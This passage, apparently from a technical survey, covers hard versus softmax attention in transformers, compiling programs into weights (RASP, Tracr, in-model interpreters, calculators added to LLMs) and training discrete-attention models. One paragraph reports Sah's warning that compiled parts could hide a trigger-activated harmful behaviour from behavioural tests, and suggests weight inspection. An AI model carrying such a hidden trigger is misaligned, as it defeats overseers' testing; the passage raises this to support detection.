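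Position embeddings that grow with the input are another way to avoid this problem. To look up position *t*, the *Cookbook* gives position *j* the score $2tj - j^2$. For *t* = 5, positions 3 to 7 score 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21. The highest score leads by only 1, but the scores fall so quickly on either side that distant tokens get very little weight. If we triple all the scores, the right position gets a weight of about 0.91 regardless of input length. However, the embeddings have to contain numbers as large as $n^2$.

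A network can also round its values after each step, but Yang and colleagues note that the known general method needs MLPs that grow with the input. The remaining option is to change softmax itself.

### Lowering the temperature

The temperature τ divides every score before softmax. Halving τ doubles every gap between scores, which raises the top token's weight from 0.13 to 0.96 in the example with 1,000 tokens and a gap of 5. As τ approaches zero, softmax approaches average-hard attention.

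Yang and colleagues proved how low a temperature is enough. Take any average-hard transformer, and let $g(n)$ be its smallest gap between a highest score and the next lower one, over all heads, positions and inputs of length *n*. This is always above zero, because there are finitely many inputs of each length. Now keep all the parameters and replace hard attention with softmax at temperature $\tau(n)$. The outputs stay within any chosen error that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/*n*, for some temperature satisfying

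$$\frac{1}{\tau(n)} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{g(n)}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{g(n)}\right)$$

where $x_{\max}(n)$ is the size of the largest entry in the network's initial vectors, or 1 if that is larger.

The proof accounts for two kinds of error in each layer. Replacing hard attention with softmax adds an error proportional to $n e^{-g/\tau}$, which falls rapidly as the temperature $\tau$ drops. But lowering the temperature also magnifies the effect of errors from the layer below on the scores, in proportion to $1/\tau$. The exponential shrinks faster than the magnification grows, so a low enough temperature always makes the total error as small as needed, although the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

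These temperatures can be extremely low. Yang and colleagues cite a general method for turning programs in S-RASP, another language in the RASP family, into average-hard transformers with gaps of order $1/n^3$. At 1,000 tokens, imitating such a transformer with softmax could require multiplying the scores by several billion.

Unique-hard attention is easier to imitate, even though softmax has no rule for breaking ties. Adding $j/2n$ to the score of each token *j* breaks ties to the right. If the original scores differ by at least 1 whenever they are not tied, this bonus is too small to override the difference, but it separates neighboring tied tokens by only $1/2n$. A temperature of order $1/n$ magnifies that gap to a fixed size. This is enough to simulate any LTL formula, because every intermediate value is true or false and an MLP can round it before errors build up. Hahn's lemma implies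 that we should not expect much weaker scaling to work, since something in the network has to grow in proportion to *n*. When a model generates text, the final length is not fixed in advance, so Yang and colleagues instead use a temperature of $1/i^2$ at position *i*.

The requirement is mild when the maximum length *N* is known and the gap *g* does not shrink. If the values are bits, the *Cookbook* shows that multiplying the queries by $\ln(8N)/g$ brings a head's output within 1/4 of the right bit. An MLP can then round it, so a softmax network that meets these conditions behaves as a discrete machine. For a gap of 1, the multiplier is about 9 for 1,000 tokens and 16 for a million.

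### Rounding small weights to zero

Limited numerical precision can turn softmax into hard attention exactly. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, analyze an idealized transformer that multiplies its scores by log *n* and rounds any number no larger than $2^{-p}$ to zero. If a token's score is *g* below the top one, its exponential relative to the top token's is

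$$e^{-g \log n} = n^{-g}$$

Once *n* reaches $2^{p/g}$, this is at most $2^{-p}$ and rounds to zero. Softmax then becomes exactly average-hard attention.

The rounding rule strongly affects the result here. With *p* = 8 and a gap of 1/2, the threshold is 65,536 tokens. At that length, if all the losing tokens tie, each has 1/256 of the top token's weight, and together they have about 256 times its weight. Rounding their weights to zero raises the top token's share from 0.4% to 100%.

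Number formats used in practice round less drastically. The bfloat16 format can store numbers as small as about $10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a *p* of roughly 126. For ordinary softmax, without the factor of log *n*, an exponential that small requires a gap of about 87. Izzo and colleagues also apply the rounding model only to one-layer transformers, because they argue that the vectors in later layers are mixtures of many tokens and are better treated as continuous.

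### Attention spreads out on longer inputs

Without the factor of log *n*, longer inputs have the opposite effect. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this dispersion. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, every attention weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\tau} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\tau}$$

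In a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, δ has a single bound that holds at every input length. Every weight in a head that attends to the whole input must therefore approach zero as the input grows.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set, using training sets of up to 16 items. The network was right 98.6% of the time on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The head's attention was sharply focused on the largest item in small sets, but approached a uniform average in large ones. Lowering the temperature whenever attention was too diffuse, without retraining, raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

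The effect also appeared in Gemma 2B, a small language model from 2024. When Veličković and colleagues asked it for the maximum of a list, attention in its first layer became more diffuse as the list grew. They then fine-tuned the model on thirty algorithmic tasks, and the version with an adaptive temperature did better on nearly all of them. This was a better test than changing the temperature after training, because the model could adjust to the adaptive temperature during fine-tuning.

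### Sparse attention on long inputs

Under softmax, every added token takes some weight from the rest. Sparse attention avoids this dispersion because it can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proved that under entmax, adding a token with a low enough score leaves all the other weights unchanged.

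They tested whether this helps with length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. They trained small transformers with 2 to 10 million parameters, mostly on sequences of up to 64 tokens. In the associative recall task, the model reads a list of keys and values, then has to output the values for four given keys. The other tasks include reversing or sorting a sequence and finding the largest item in a set.

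Vasylenko and colleagues compared ordinary softmax, softmax with scores multiplied by a learned multiple of log *n*, entmax with α = 1.5, and an adaptive entmax. In the adaptive version, each head learns to rescale its scores according to the sequence length and the current token.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Log-scaled softmax | Entmax | Adaptive entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 4,096 tokens | 97.8% | 98.3% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
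| Recall, 65,536 tokens | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reversal, 128 tokens | 0% | 0% | 86.0% | 99.8% |
| Reversal, 256 tokens | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Sorting, 256 tokens | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Largest item, 4,096 items | 24.1% | 44.7% | 36.8% | 62.7% |

The models for the last task trained on sets of at most 16 items. On the other tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

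These results are evidence that more discrete attention does not always reduce capability. However, giving some tokens zero weight was not enough by itself, since plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 4,096 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues explain that the range of scores tends to widen as inputs grow, so a fixed rule can discard tokens that matter. Adaptive scaling alone was not enough either, since softmax with the same kind of scaling reached only 21.7% on recall at 65,536 tokens. Top-32 attention, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, also failed, falling to 6.2% at 1,024 tokens.

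Copying a sequence did not benefit from sparsity. At 4,096 tokens, log-scaled softmax scored 95.8%, adaptive entmax 86.6% and ordinary softmax 85.5%. The adaptive model had learned to spread its attention more widely on this task.

The gains also depend on how the model represents positions. For every task in the table except the largest-item task, half of the heads have no position information and the other half use ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With rotary embeddings, a common alternative that rotates queries and keys by position-dependent angles, no method scored above 5% on recall at 256 tokens. The reported numbers are for the best of several training runs, and for most tasks Vasylenko and colleagues picked checkpoints by their accuracy at eight times the training length, so an ordinary training run might do worse.

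If a head uses both ALiBi and entmax, we can prove from the range of its scores alone that distant tokens get a weight of exactly zero. For example, if the scores vary by at most 10 before ALiBi's penalty is applied, the penalty is 0.5 per token and α is 1.5, then any token more than 25 positions back gets zero weight.

The advantage also appeared in language models with 420 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, trained with a context of 2,048 tokens. All the versions performed about equally on short tests. On a simple test of finding a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of filler, adaptive entmax scored 97.4%, log-scaled softmax 75.2%, plain entmax 1.2% and softmax 0.8%. With modified rotary embeddings, plain entmax scored 100% and adaptive entmax 94.0%, so the best version of entmax depends on how the model encodes position.

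Even the successful models use sparse attention, not hard attention. On the largest-item task, raising α to 16 made plain entmax sharper and improved accuracy on 4,096 items from 36.8% to 53.4%. Raising it to 64 cut accuracy to 28.1%. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that collapse onto a single token and leave no gradient for training.

### How concentrated attention is in trained models

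Researchers often measure how concentrated attention is by its entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.21 for LLaMA-8B, equivalent to dividing the weight equally among about three tokens. Without the first token, the average is 2.61, equivalent to about 14 tokens. The difference comes from the attention sink, heads' tendency to give a large weight to the first token whatever it is. A head with 90% of its weight on the sink looks almost hard, but the remaining 10% may carry the information that matters.

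Attention can also have a few large weights and many small ones that add up. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) distinguishes the number of large weights from the number of tokens needed to cover most of the total weight. In the example with 1,000 tokens and a gap of 5, one token stands out with a weight of 0.13, but it takes 886 tokens to cover 90% of the total.

Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A head with a difference of 5.7 that attends to all 4,000 tokens can give any one of them at most about 7% of the weight, so most of these heads cannot have been close to hard attention on the full text. Some heads had much larger differences, up to 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B, but even 32.7 is far below the 87 needed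 for weights to round to zero in bfloat16. Attention looks much more diffuse in these figures than in the LLaMA entropies, perhaps because the texts differed in length or the two groups computed the scores differently.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that training models on longer sequences made their attention sparser at every test length from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Dispersion may therefore be a problem mainly on inputs longer than those in training.

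Heads also differ greatly in how concentrated their attention is, which averages obscure. According to *CRISP* (2026), low-entropy heads concentrate on predictable places, such as the sink, particular tokens that many queries attend to, and tokens at a fixed distance from the query. High-entropy heads spread their weight widely without a dominant pattern. Concentration also varies from token to token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that in reasoning models, some tokens draw on a few selected positions, not necessarily nearby, while others combine information from many.

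Replacing softmax with hard attention in a trained model is therefore risky, even for heads that look sharp. Veličković and colleagues explain that a head can sharpen its attention only through larger query and key parameters, which encourage overfitting, so the wrong token sometimes gets the highest score. When that happens, softmax still gives the right token some weight, but hard attention gives it none.

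Some heads are useful because they spread their attention over many tokens. In one construction from the *Cookbook*, odd positions have the value 1, even positions have the value −1, and a head averages all values up to the current position. The result is 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 everywhere else, so an MLP can detect where the text begins. This head is easy to describe even though its attention has the highest possible entropy. Average-hard attention reproduces it only if all the scores tie exactly. If one score is 0.01 higher than the rest, softmax computes almost the same average, but average-hard attention reads only that token. A discrete description of such a head must therefore use counting or averaging, as in C-RASP, rather than a lookup.

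## Writing a program directly into a transformer's weights

A compiler can translate a program into a transformer's weights. The weights come from a program someone wrote rather than from training, so we know what the network computes without having to work it out afterward. Most compiled transformers use hard attention, or softmax attention with the scores scaled up until it behaves like hard attention.

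### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Boolean RASP and C-RASP are later, more restricted variants. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per token. The built-in variable `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions, counting from 0. Element-wise operations, such as adding two sequences, act on each position separately, as an MLP does. The instruction `select` compares all pairs of positions and returns a table of the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions selected in that table. A `select` followed by an `aggregate` therefore describes a head with average-hard attention.

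This program reverses its input:

```
all     = select(1, 1, ==)
length  = 1 / aggregate(all, indicator(indices == 0))
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "stop", the first line selects every position for every query, because 1 always equals 1. The second line writes a 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). The average is 1/4 at every position, and dividing 1 by it gives the length, 4. This indirect method is necessary because `aggregate` can only average.

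The third line works out which position each letter's place should read from. Subtracting the indices (0, 1, 2, 3) and then 1 from the length gives (3, 2, 1, 0), so the table is

$$\text{flip} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row selects exactly one position, so the last line copies a single letter per position and outputs "pots". (RASP heads can look at later tokens as well as earlier ones.)

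Each `aggregate` takes one head, and the second depends on the result of the first, so the program needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same task to test this count. Two-layer networks averaged 99.9% accuracy, and one-layer networks averaged 23.1%.

In the trained two-layer network, the second head's attention matched `flip`. The first head gave the last token more weight instead of averaging uniformly, so the network apparently found the length in another way. The sorting program also needs two layers, but trained networks with one layer scored 99.0%, seemingly by counting how often each letter of their small alphabet occurred. A program can therefore solve a task correctly but may not describe how a trained network solves it.

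### From program to weights

RASP gives the number of heads and layers but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that produces them. One of their example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first converts the program into a graph of which variables depend on which. It then lists the values each variable might take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. Next, it translates each operation separately. A selector becomes the query and key matrices of an attention head, and `aggregate` becomes the matrices that move values. An element-wise function becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table for categorical variables and as a piecewise linear function for numerical ones. Finally, Tracr arranges these components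 in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.

Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and sets the weights. In the x example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which includes the letter, its position, a marker for the start of the text and a constant 1. Another holds `is_x`, which an MLP sets to 1 wherever the letter is x. The last holds the fraction, which an attention head computes by averaging `is_x`.

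This network's state is as easy to read as a table with labeled columns. Hard attention alone shows where the heads read from, but the compiler makes what they move equally legible. The tradeoff is that Tracr omits layer normalization and restricts attention to categories. It also requires the start marker, because softmax weights always sum to one and a head whose selector picks nothing must still put its weight on some position.

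### What happens when the variables have to share space

Trained networks do not have a separate dimension for every feature, so Lindner and colleagues tested a compiled network with fewer dimensions. They trained one matrix to compress the residual stream into a smaller space and left all other weights unchanged. The training penalized both wrong outputs and deviations from the original network's layer outputs.

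The x network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, Lindner and colleagues found that the input variable for the letter x, `is_x` and the fraction mostly kept their own dimensions. The other letters, which do not matter for the task, disappeared. The directions for the positions overlapped, as the superposition hypothesis predicts for concepts that are never active together. The directions for "this letter is x" and `is_x` also partly overlapped, probably because they carry nearly the same information. Earlier toy models of superposition had not included variables that depend on each other in this way.

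Compression changed a second network, which sorts numbers, more than intended. The network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original network stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network stored it as a quantity along a single dimension. The program still predicted the compressed network's output but no longer described exactly how the network computed it.

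### Answer keys for interpretability tools

Compiled transformers are also useful for testing tools for interpreting trained ones. Normally nobody knows the true circuit in a network, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. In the x network, the true circuit is one MLP and one attention head. Because the network's layers come in pairs, it also contains a head and an MLP that do nothing. A tool that includes either of them in the circuit is wrong. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way in 2023 to evaluate ACDC, an automatic circuit finder.

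Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own separate set of dimensions. An interpretability tool could therefore do well on them and still fail on networks with superposition. Lindner and colleagues accept this limitation and call such tests a minimum bar. Compression makes compiled networks more realistic, but the sorting example shows that it can also change the computation, so that the original program no longer correctly describes it.

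*InterpBench* (2024) offers a better compromise, a set of 86 small transformers with trained weights and known circuits. Training swaps internal activations between two inputs and requires the output to change as it would in the program. It also penalizes the network if parts outside the intended circuit affect the answer. On these models, ACDC found the true circuits substantially better than an older method called subnetwork probing. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections.

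Each of these models still performs a single algorithmic task, whereas a language model performs many at once. *InterpBench* argues that a tool that fails on such easy cases will not be faithful on large models either. That is plausible for general circuit finders, but a tool that relies on patterns found only in large networks could fail here and still be faithful on those networks. Passing the test is weaker evidence of how a tool will perform on large models, since none of the models tested has many circuits competing for the same dimensions.

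### Loops, and what training finds instead

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds them by compiling programs into a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly until a stopping condition holds. It also describes each MLP as a list of if-then rules, which can be far shorter than a lookup table of every combination of variable values. One ALTA program translates simple commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

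The loop makes it easy to compute PARITY, which a unique-hard transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first one counts as done. In every round, a position whose left neighbor is done combines the neighbor's parity with its own bit and is then done too. On the input 101 this takes two rounds:

| Round | Parity at each position | Done |
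|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After round 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After round 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The final 0 means the number of 1s is even. Hahn's theorem does not apply because the number of layers grows with the input.

Shaw and colleagues then asked why training does not find such programs. They compared two versions of this program with a third that counts the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the count is even. All three are correct, but a training set of strings with at most 20 bits does not use every part of each program, so they removed the parts that the training set did not need. They also proved that if a program has any such parts, some of its compiled weights can change freely without affecting any prediction on the training set.

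The trimmed counting program failed on strings with more than 20 ones because it had no rule for a count of 21. The loop that identifies neighbors by absolute position failed on longer strings because it had no information about position 21. Only the loop that identifies neighbors by relative position worked at every length. When Shaw and colleagues trained MLPs to imitate each program step by step, the MLPs generalized in the same way as the trimmed programs.

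Transformers trained only on inputs and outputs behaved like the counting program, even when they had enough repeated layers to learn the relative loop. Training seems to have favored the counting program because it needs fewer layers, even though it has 31 rules after trimming and the loop has only 7. For the "jump twice" task, Shaw and colleagues trained networks with up to 512 layers, and all of them generalized poorly. Compilation can therefore provide algorithms that an architecture can express but ordinary training does not find.

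### A computer that runs inside a transformer

A more ambitious option is to compile an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) did this by keeping both instructions and memory in the input sequence and running the layers in a loop. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, still listed program size and the range of operations as major limits on compiling into weights.

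In March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how the company built it. The weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C programs can be compiled to. The program goes into the prompt, and the model writes out the program's execution token by token. To add 3 and 5, the model puts 3 on a stack, puts 5 on top, replaces both with 8 and outputs 8. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The network Tzamos shows has only 7 layers, a 36-dimensional residual stream and 18 heads per layer, so each key and query consists of two numbers.

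Some heads keep running totals, such as the height of the stack. The three steps that lead to 8 change the height by +1, +1 and −1. A head that weights all three equally gets an average of 1/3, and multiplying that by the number of steps gives the current height, 1.

Other heads fetch values from memory. A value stored at address *j* gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a request for address *t* has the query $(t, 1)$. The score is their dot product, the same formula that *The Transformer Cookbook* uses to look up positions:

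$$2tj - j^2 = t^2 - (t-j)^2$$

The right-hand side shows that the score is highest when *j* equals *t*, and 1 lower at the neighboring addresses. The key needs its minus sign, which one copy of the article omits. Without it, a request for address 5 would give addresses 4, 5 and 6 scores of 56, 75 and 96, and the head would read from the largest address in memory.

This works only if the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish very large scores that differ by 1. The common 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, which is 4,096 squared, so neighboring addresses beyond 4,096 can get the same score. The 64-bit format raises the address limit to about 95 million.

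If a program writes to the same address twice, both entries have the same score, and average-hard attention would return the average of the old and new values. Yang and colleagues break ties with a small bonus for later tokens, which would solve this. The bonus can go into the second number of the key, so two dimensions are still enough.

### Why the lookups are fast

Hard attention also makes these lookups faster. Softmax needs the score of every earlier token, so a run of a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons per head. Hard attention needs only the token whose key scores highest. If the keys are two-dimensional, the highest-scoring key lies on their convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around the points. A search can find it in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is about 20 for a million. Tzamos suggests approximating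 softmax by retrieving only the top *k* tokens in the same way. The method extends to three dimensions but becomes less efficient in higher dimensions, and ordinary heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions.

Tzamos reports speeds above 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. A compiled Sudoku solver got every puzzle right on benchmarks where trained networks do poorly, and it solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At that speed, three minutes produces about five million tokens, so the trace, like Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku logs, is far too long for a person to read. Tzamos adds that if the solver is correct, the transformer will execute it correctly for every puzzle. This also requires the interpreter's weights to be correct, but people need to check those only once for all programs.

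The announcement came without code. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes a reconstruction based on the article alone. An AI system did most of the work in a day and a half. The reconstruction has 12 instructions and 964 parameters, and its traces matched those of a reference interpreter token for token on every test program. With 50,000 stored entries, the fast lookup was 35 times faster than scanning them all. These results confirm that the mechanism works at a small scale, but they do not confirm the full WebAssembly interpreter or its speed. Percepta has since published code that includes the fast lookup and compiles programs directly into weights.

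The reconstruction also included an attempt to train an executor instead of compiling one. The trained network got at most 39 of 50 traces completely right. It learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably.

Turkcan's *Loom* instead stores the machine's whole state in a fixed-size grid that the model's 8 layers repeatedly update. A version with 4.7 million parameters has room for 928 instructions. The memory does not grow as the program runs, but the grid keeps no full history to inspect afterwards.

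### Adding compiled parts to a language model

None of these machines can hold a conversation. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) instead compiled calculators for numbers of up to six digits into two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. As in Tracr, the calculators need their own dimensions, and the pretrained models had no unused ones. When Sah freed some of Granite's 2,560 dimensions for the calculator, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14 to more than 1,700. Adding 1,140 new dimensions instead kept perplexity at 14.

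The calculators also have to work with the models' existing attention. In Granite, Sah designed heads whose score before scaling is 1 at the desired distance and below −0.35 at every other distance up to 1,024 tokens. Scaling up the scores widens this gap, so softmax behaves almost like a lookup.

On 1,200 arithmetic problems, Granite's accuracy rose from 16% to 97% and Qwen's from 47% to 99.5%. Scores on general language tests hardly changed. Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples reached only 42% for Granite and 62% for Qwen on a similar set of problems. The calculators increased memory use by about 1 gigabyte in Granite and 3 in Qwen.

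The remaining errors show that a model with an exact calculator can still give wrong answers. With 32-bit arithmetic, Granite's calculator was right every time, but the language model sometimes added a decimal point and more digits after the calculator had finished. If these count as errors, Granite's score falls to 91%. A simple rule that sends each problem to Python scored 100%.

Compiled parts can also be hard to notice. Sah's calculators stayed completely inactive on more than 10,000 inputs that were not arithmetic problems of the right form. Sah warns that someone could use the same technique to hide a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, and that ordinary behavioral tests could not reliably find it. Inspectors would have to examine the weights, for example by looking for extra dimensions or for blocks disconnected from the rest.

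A compiled part of a model can still be illegible. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes a compiler that writes a small trained network into a Qwen model. The compiled part reproduces the small network's calculations exactly, but this does not explain what the small network has learned.

### Compared with calling ordinary code

For most purposes, a language model can get the same exactness with much less computation by calling an ordinary program. Percepta's interpreter runs at 30,000 tokens per second and uses up to five tokens per instruction, so it executes between 6,000 and 30,000 instructions per second, while a single core of a modern processor executes billions. Ordinary code is also easier to read and test than weights, and it can be easier to write well. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading language models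 managed to write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, but the programs they wrote for the same games always scored higher.

Tzamos argues that a tool call is opaque because the model receives only the result, while running the program inside the model makes every step visible. But an ordinary interpreter can also log its steps. Sah makes a stronger argument for a narrower setting, that of organizations that don't let a model run outside code because doing so gives attackers another way to break in. A calculator compiled into the model's weights needs no outside code.

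austegard.com suggests another advantage, which is that gradients can pass through a computation inside the network, so one could train the whole system together. With hard lookups this is only partly true. Gradients can adjust the values that a head reads, but not its choice of address.

Compilation is limited mainly by what people can write as a program. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and nobody has an exact program for judging whether a request is harmful or an argument is sound. Trained weights would still have to handle these tasks. They would also have to turn a user's question into inputs for the compiled part, and a proof that a calculator adds correctly does not guarantee that the model will give it the right numbers.

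## Training a transformer with discrete attention from scratch

For tasks that nobody can write a program for, a network has to learn its weights from examples, but hard attention makes it difficult to use gradient descent, the usual training method. Researchers have found ways around this and trained small transformers that translate exactly into Python code, though these models are usually less accurate than standard transformers.

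### Why picking the maximum gives no gradient

In the earlier example, a head scores four tokens at 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Suppose the correct output is 20, the second token's value, and the loss is the squared error. Hard attention reads the first token and outputs 10, for a loss of 100. Raising the second score from 1.5 to 1.6 changes nothing, because the first token still has the highest score. The loss stays at 100 until the second score passes 2, then drops to 0. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no information about which score to raise.

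Training with softmax and switching to hard attention at the end can fail because the softmax gradient doesn't always favor the right token. In the example, the output of 17.4 is too low, so training raises the scores of all tokens with values above 17.4. It raises the fourth token's score fastest, because its value of 40 increases the average most. The head can then output 20 by giving two thirds of its weight to the first token and one third to the fourth, without learning to select the second.

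*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) shows that a trained soft-attention model can classify correctly while giving its highest score to an irrelevant part of the input. In one experiment, each input had nine segments, only one of which determined the label. The model got every label right but scored the relevant segment highest only about 67% of the time. It in effect treated one of the three classes as background, and its classifier learned to recognize the resulting mixtures of segments. The same simple architecture could have attended to the relevant segment every time, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. If this model were switched to hard attention, which reads only the highest-scoring segment, it would read the wrong one about a third of the time.

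### Estimating a gradient anyway

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, treats the softmax weights as probabilities. It draws one token *t* at random, computes the loss $L_t$ that results from reading only that token, and estimates the gradient for each score *j* as

$$\hat g_j = L_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t=j] - \alpha_j\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=j]$ is 1 if the draw picked token *j* and 0 otherwise. On average over many draws, this is exactly the gradient of the expected loss. Single draws can be far from the average, however. Subtracting a typical loss from $L_t$ reduces the variance but doesn't eliminate it. A model with hundreds of heads and positions also makes many draws at once and gets back a single loss, which doesn't show which draw was at fault.

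The straight-through method uses the hard choice to compute the output and softmax's derivatives to compute the gradient. This adds little noise, but the gradient is biased because it belongs to a different function from the one that computes the output. The table gives the gradients for the example. A negative gradient means training raises the score.

| Method | Second score | Fourth score |
|---|---|---|
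| Hard attention | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | −4.1 | −8.0 |
| Straight-through | −15.9 | −31.1 |
| REINFORCE, average | −27.7 | +21.4 |
| REINFORCE, single draws | −123 to 0 | −7 to +372 |

Straight-through training raises the fourth token's score about twice as fast as the second's, even though reading the fourth token would quadruple the loss. This example is harder on the method than most real cases, because the values in real heads are long vectors and a blend of wrong ones rarely equals the right one.

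Gumbel-softmax, the most common choice in this field, adds random noise $g_j$ to every score before applying softmax with a temperature τ:

$$\tilde\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each token's probability of having the highest noisy score is exactly its softmax probability. If the four noisy scores are 1.7, 2.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights at a temperature of 3 are 0.28, 0.35, 0.19 and 0.18. At a temperature of 0.1, the second token's weight is 0.999.

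Neither temperature is ideal. At 3, the gradient is smooth, but the later layers train on blends that will not exist in the final model. At 0.1, the weights are almost discrete, but they barely change with the scores except when two noisy scores nearly tie, where they change sharply.

Most researchers therefore use annealing, which means starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training. If the temperature falls too fast, the choices become fixed before the network has found good ones. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports a strong effect of this kind in a model that writes small discrete programs. In runs of 100,000 steps, accuracy was 0% when the temperature fell over the first 1,000 steps, 41% when it fell over the first 5,000, and 100% when it fell over the first 10,000 or more.

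### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used annealed Gumbel-softmax to train transformers that translate directly into Python. Their main constraint, taken from Tracr, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The stream begins with two variables, the token and its position. Each head or MLP appends one new variable and leaves the old ones unchanged.

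A head in a Transformer Program consists of four discrete choices. Three select the variables it uses as query, key and value. The fourth is a matching rule that assigns one key value to each possible query value, such as "if the query is 5, look for a 4". If each variable can take *k* values, the rule is a *k* × *k* table with a single 1 in every row. The head attends to the nearest token that matches, or to the first token if none does, and copies that token's value. A second type of head sums a number over all matching tokens, which lets it count. Each MLP reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

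During training, each of these choices is a probability distribution, and the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data. Friedman and colleagues then keep the most probable option for each choice and print each head as a series of if-statements. The program is equivalent to the discretized network, so it is faithful by construction. Only the final classifier remains numerical. It adds up a learned weight for each variable and outputs the answer with the highest total.

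The simplest model has two layers with one head each. It reads a string that ends in a letter and has to output the number that followed that letter earlier in the string. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The model scored 100% on the test set. Its two heads form the same induction circuit that researchers had earlier found in ordinary language models.

The excerpt below comes from a larger learned program, with names shortened and repetitive branches left out. The task, double histogram, is to output for each token the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as it does. For "abbc" the answer is 2112, because a and c both occur once and only b occurs twice.

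```
def same(query, key):
    if query == "0": return key == "0"
    if query == "1": return key == "1"
    # likewise for "2" to "5"
```

count = aggregate_sum(select(tokens, tokens, same), ones)

def mlp(count):
    if count in {0, 1}: return 4
    return 0
```

The head counts how often each token occurs. The MLP then outputs 4 if the token is unique and 0 otherwise. These numbers are arbitrary labels that get their meaning only from the classifier's weights. A 0 makes the answers 1 and 2 more likely and larger answers less likely. This is sensible for inputs of at most eight tokens, because if one token appears many times, few others can appear equally often. Each line is clear, but this part of the program implements a rule of thumb rather than the definition of the task.

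### How accurate the programs are

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from the original RASP paper. The bracket tasks had inputs of up to 16 tokens, and the others had up to 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 8. They trained each configuration five times and reported results for the best model. Accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct, and the line counts are for the programs before and after automatic shortening.

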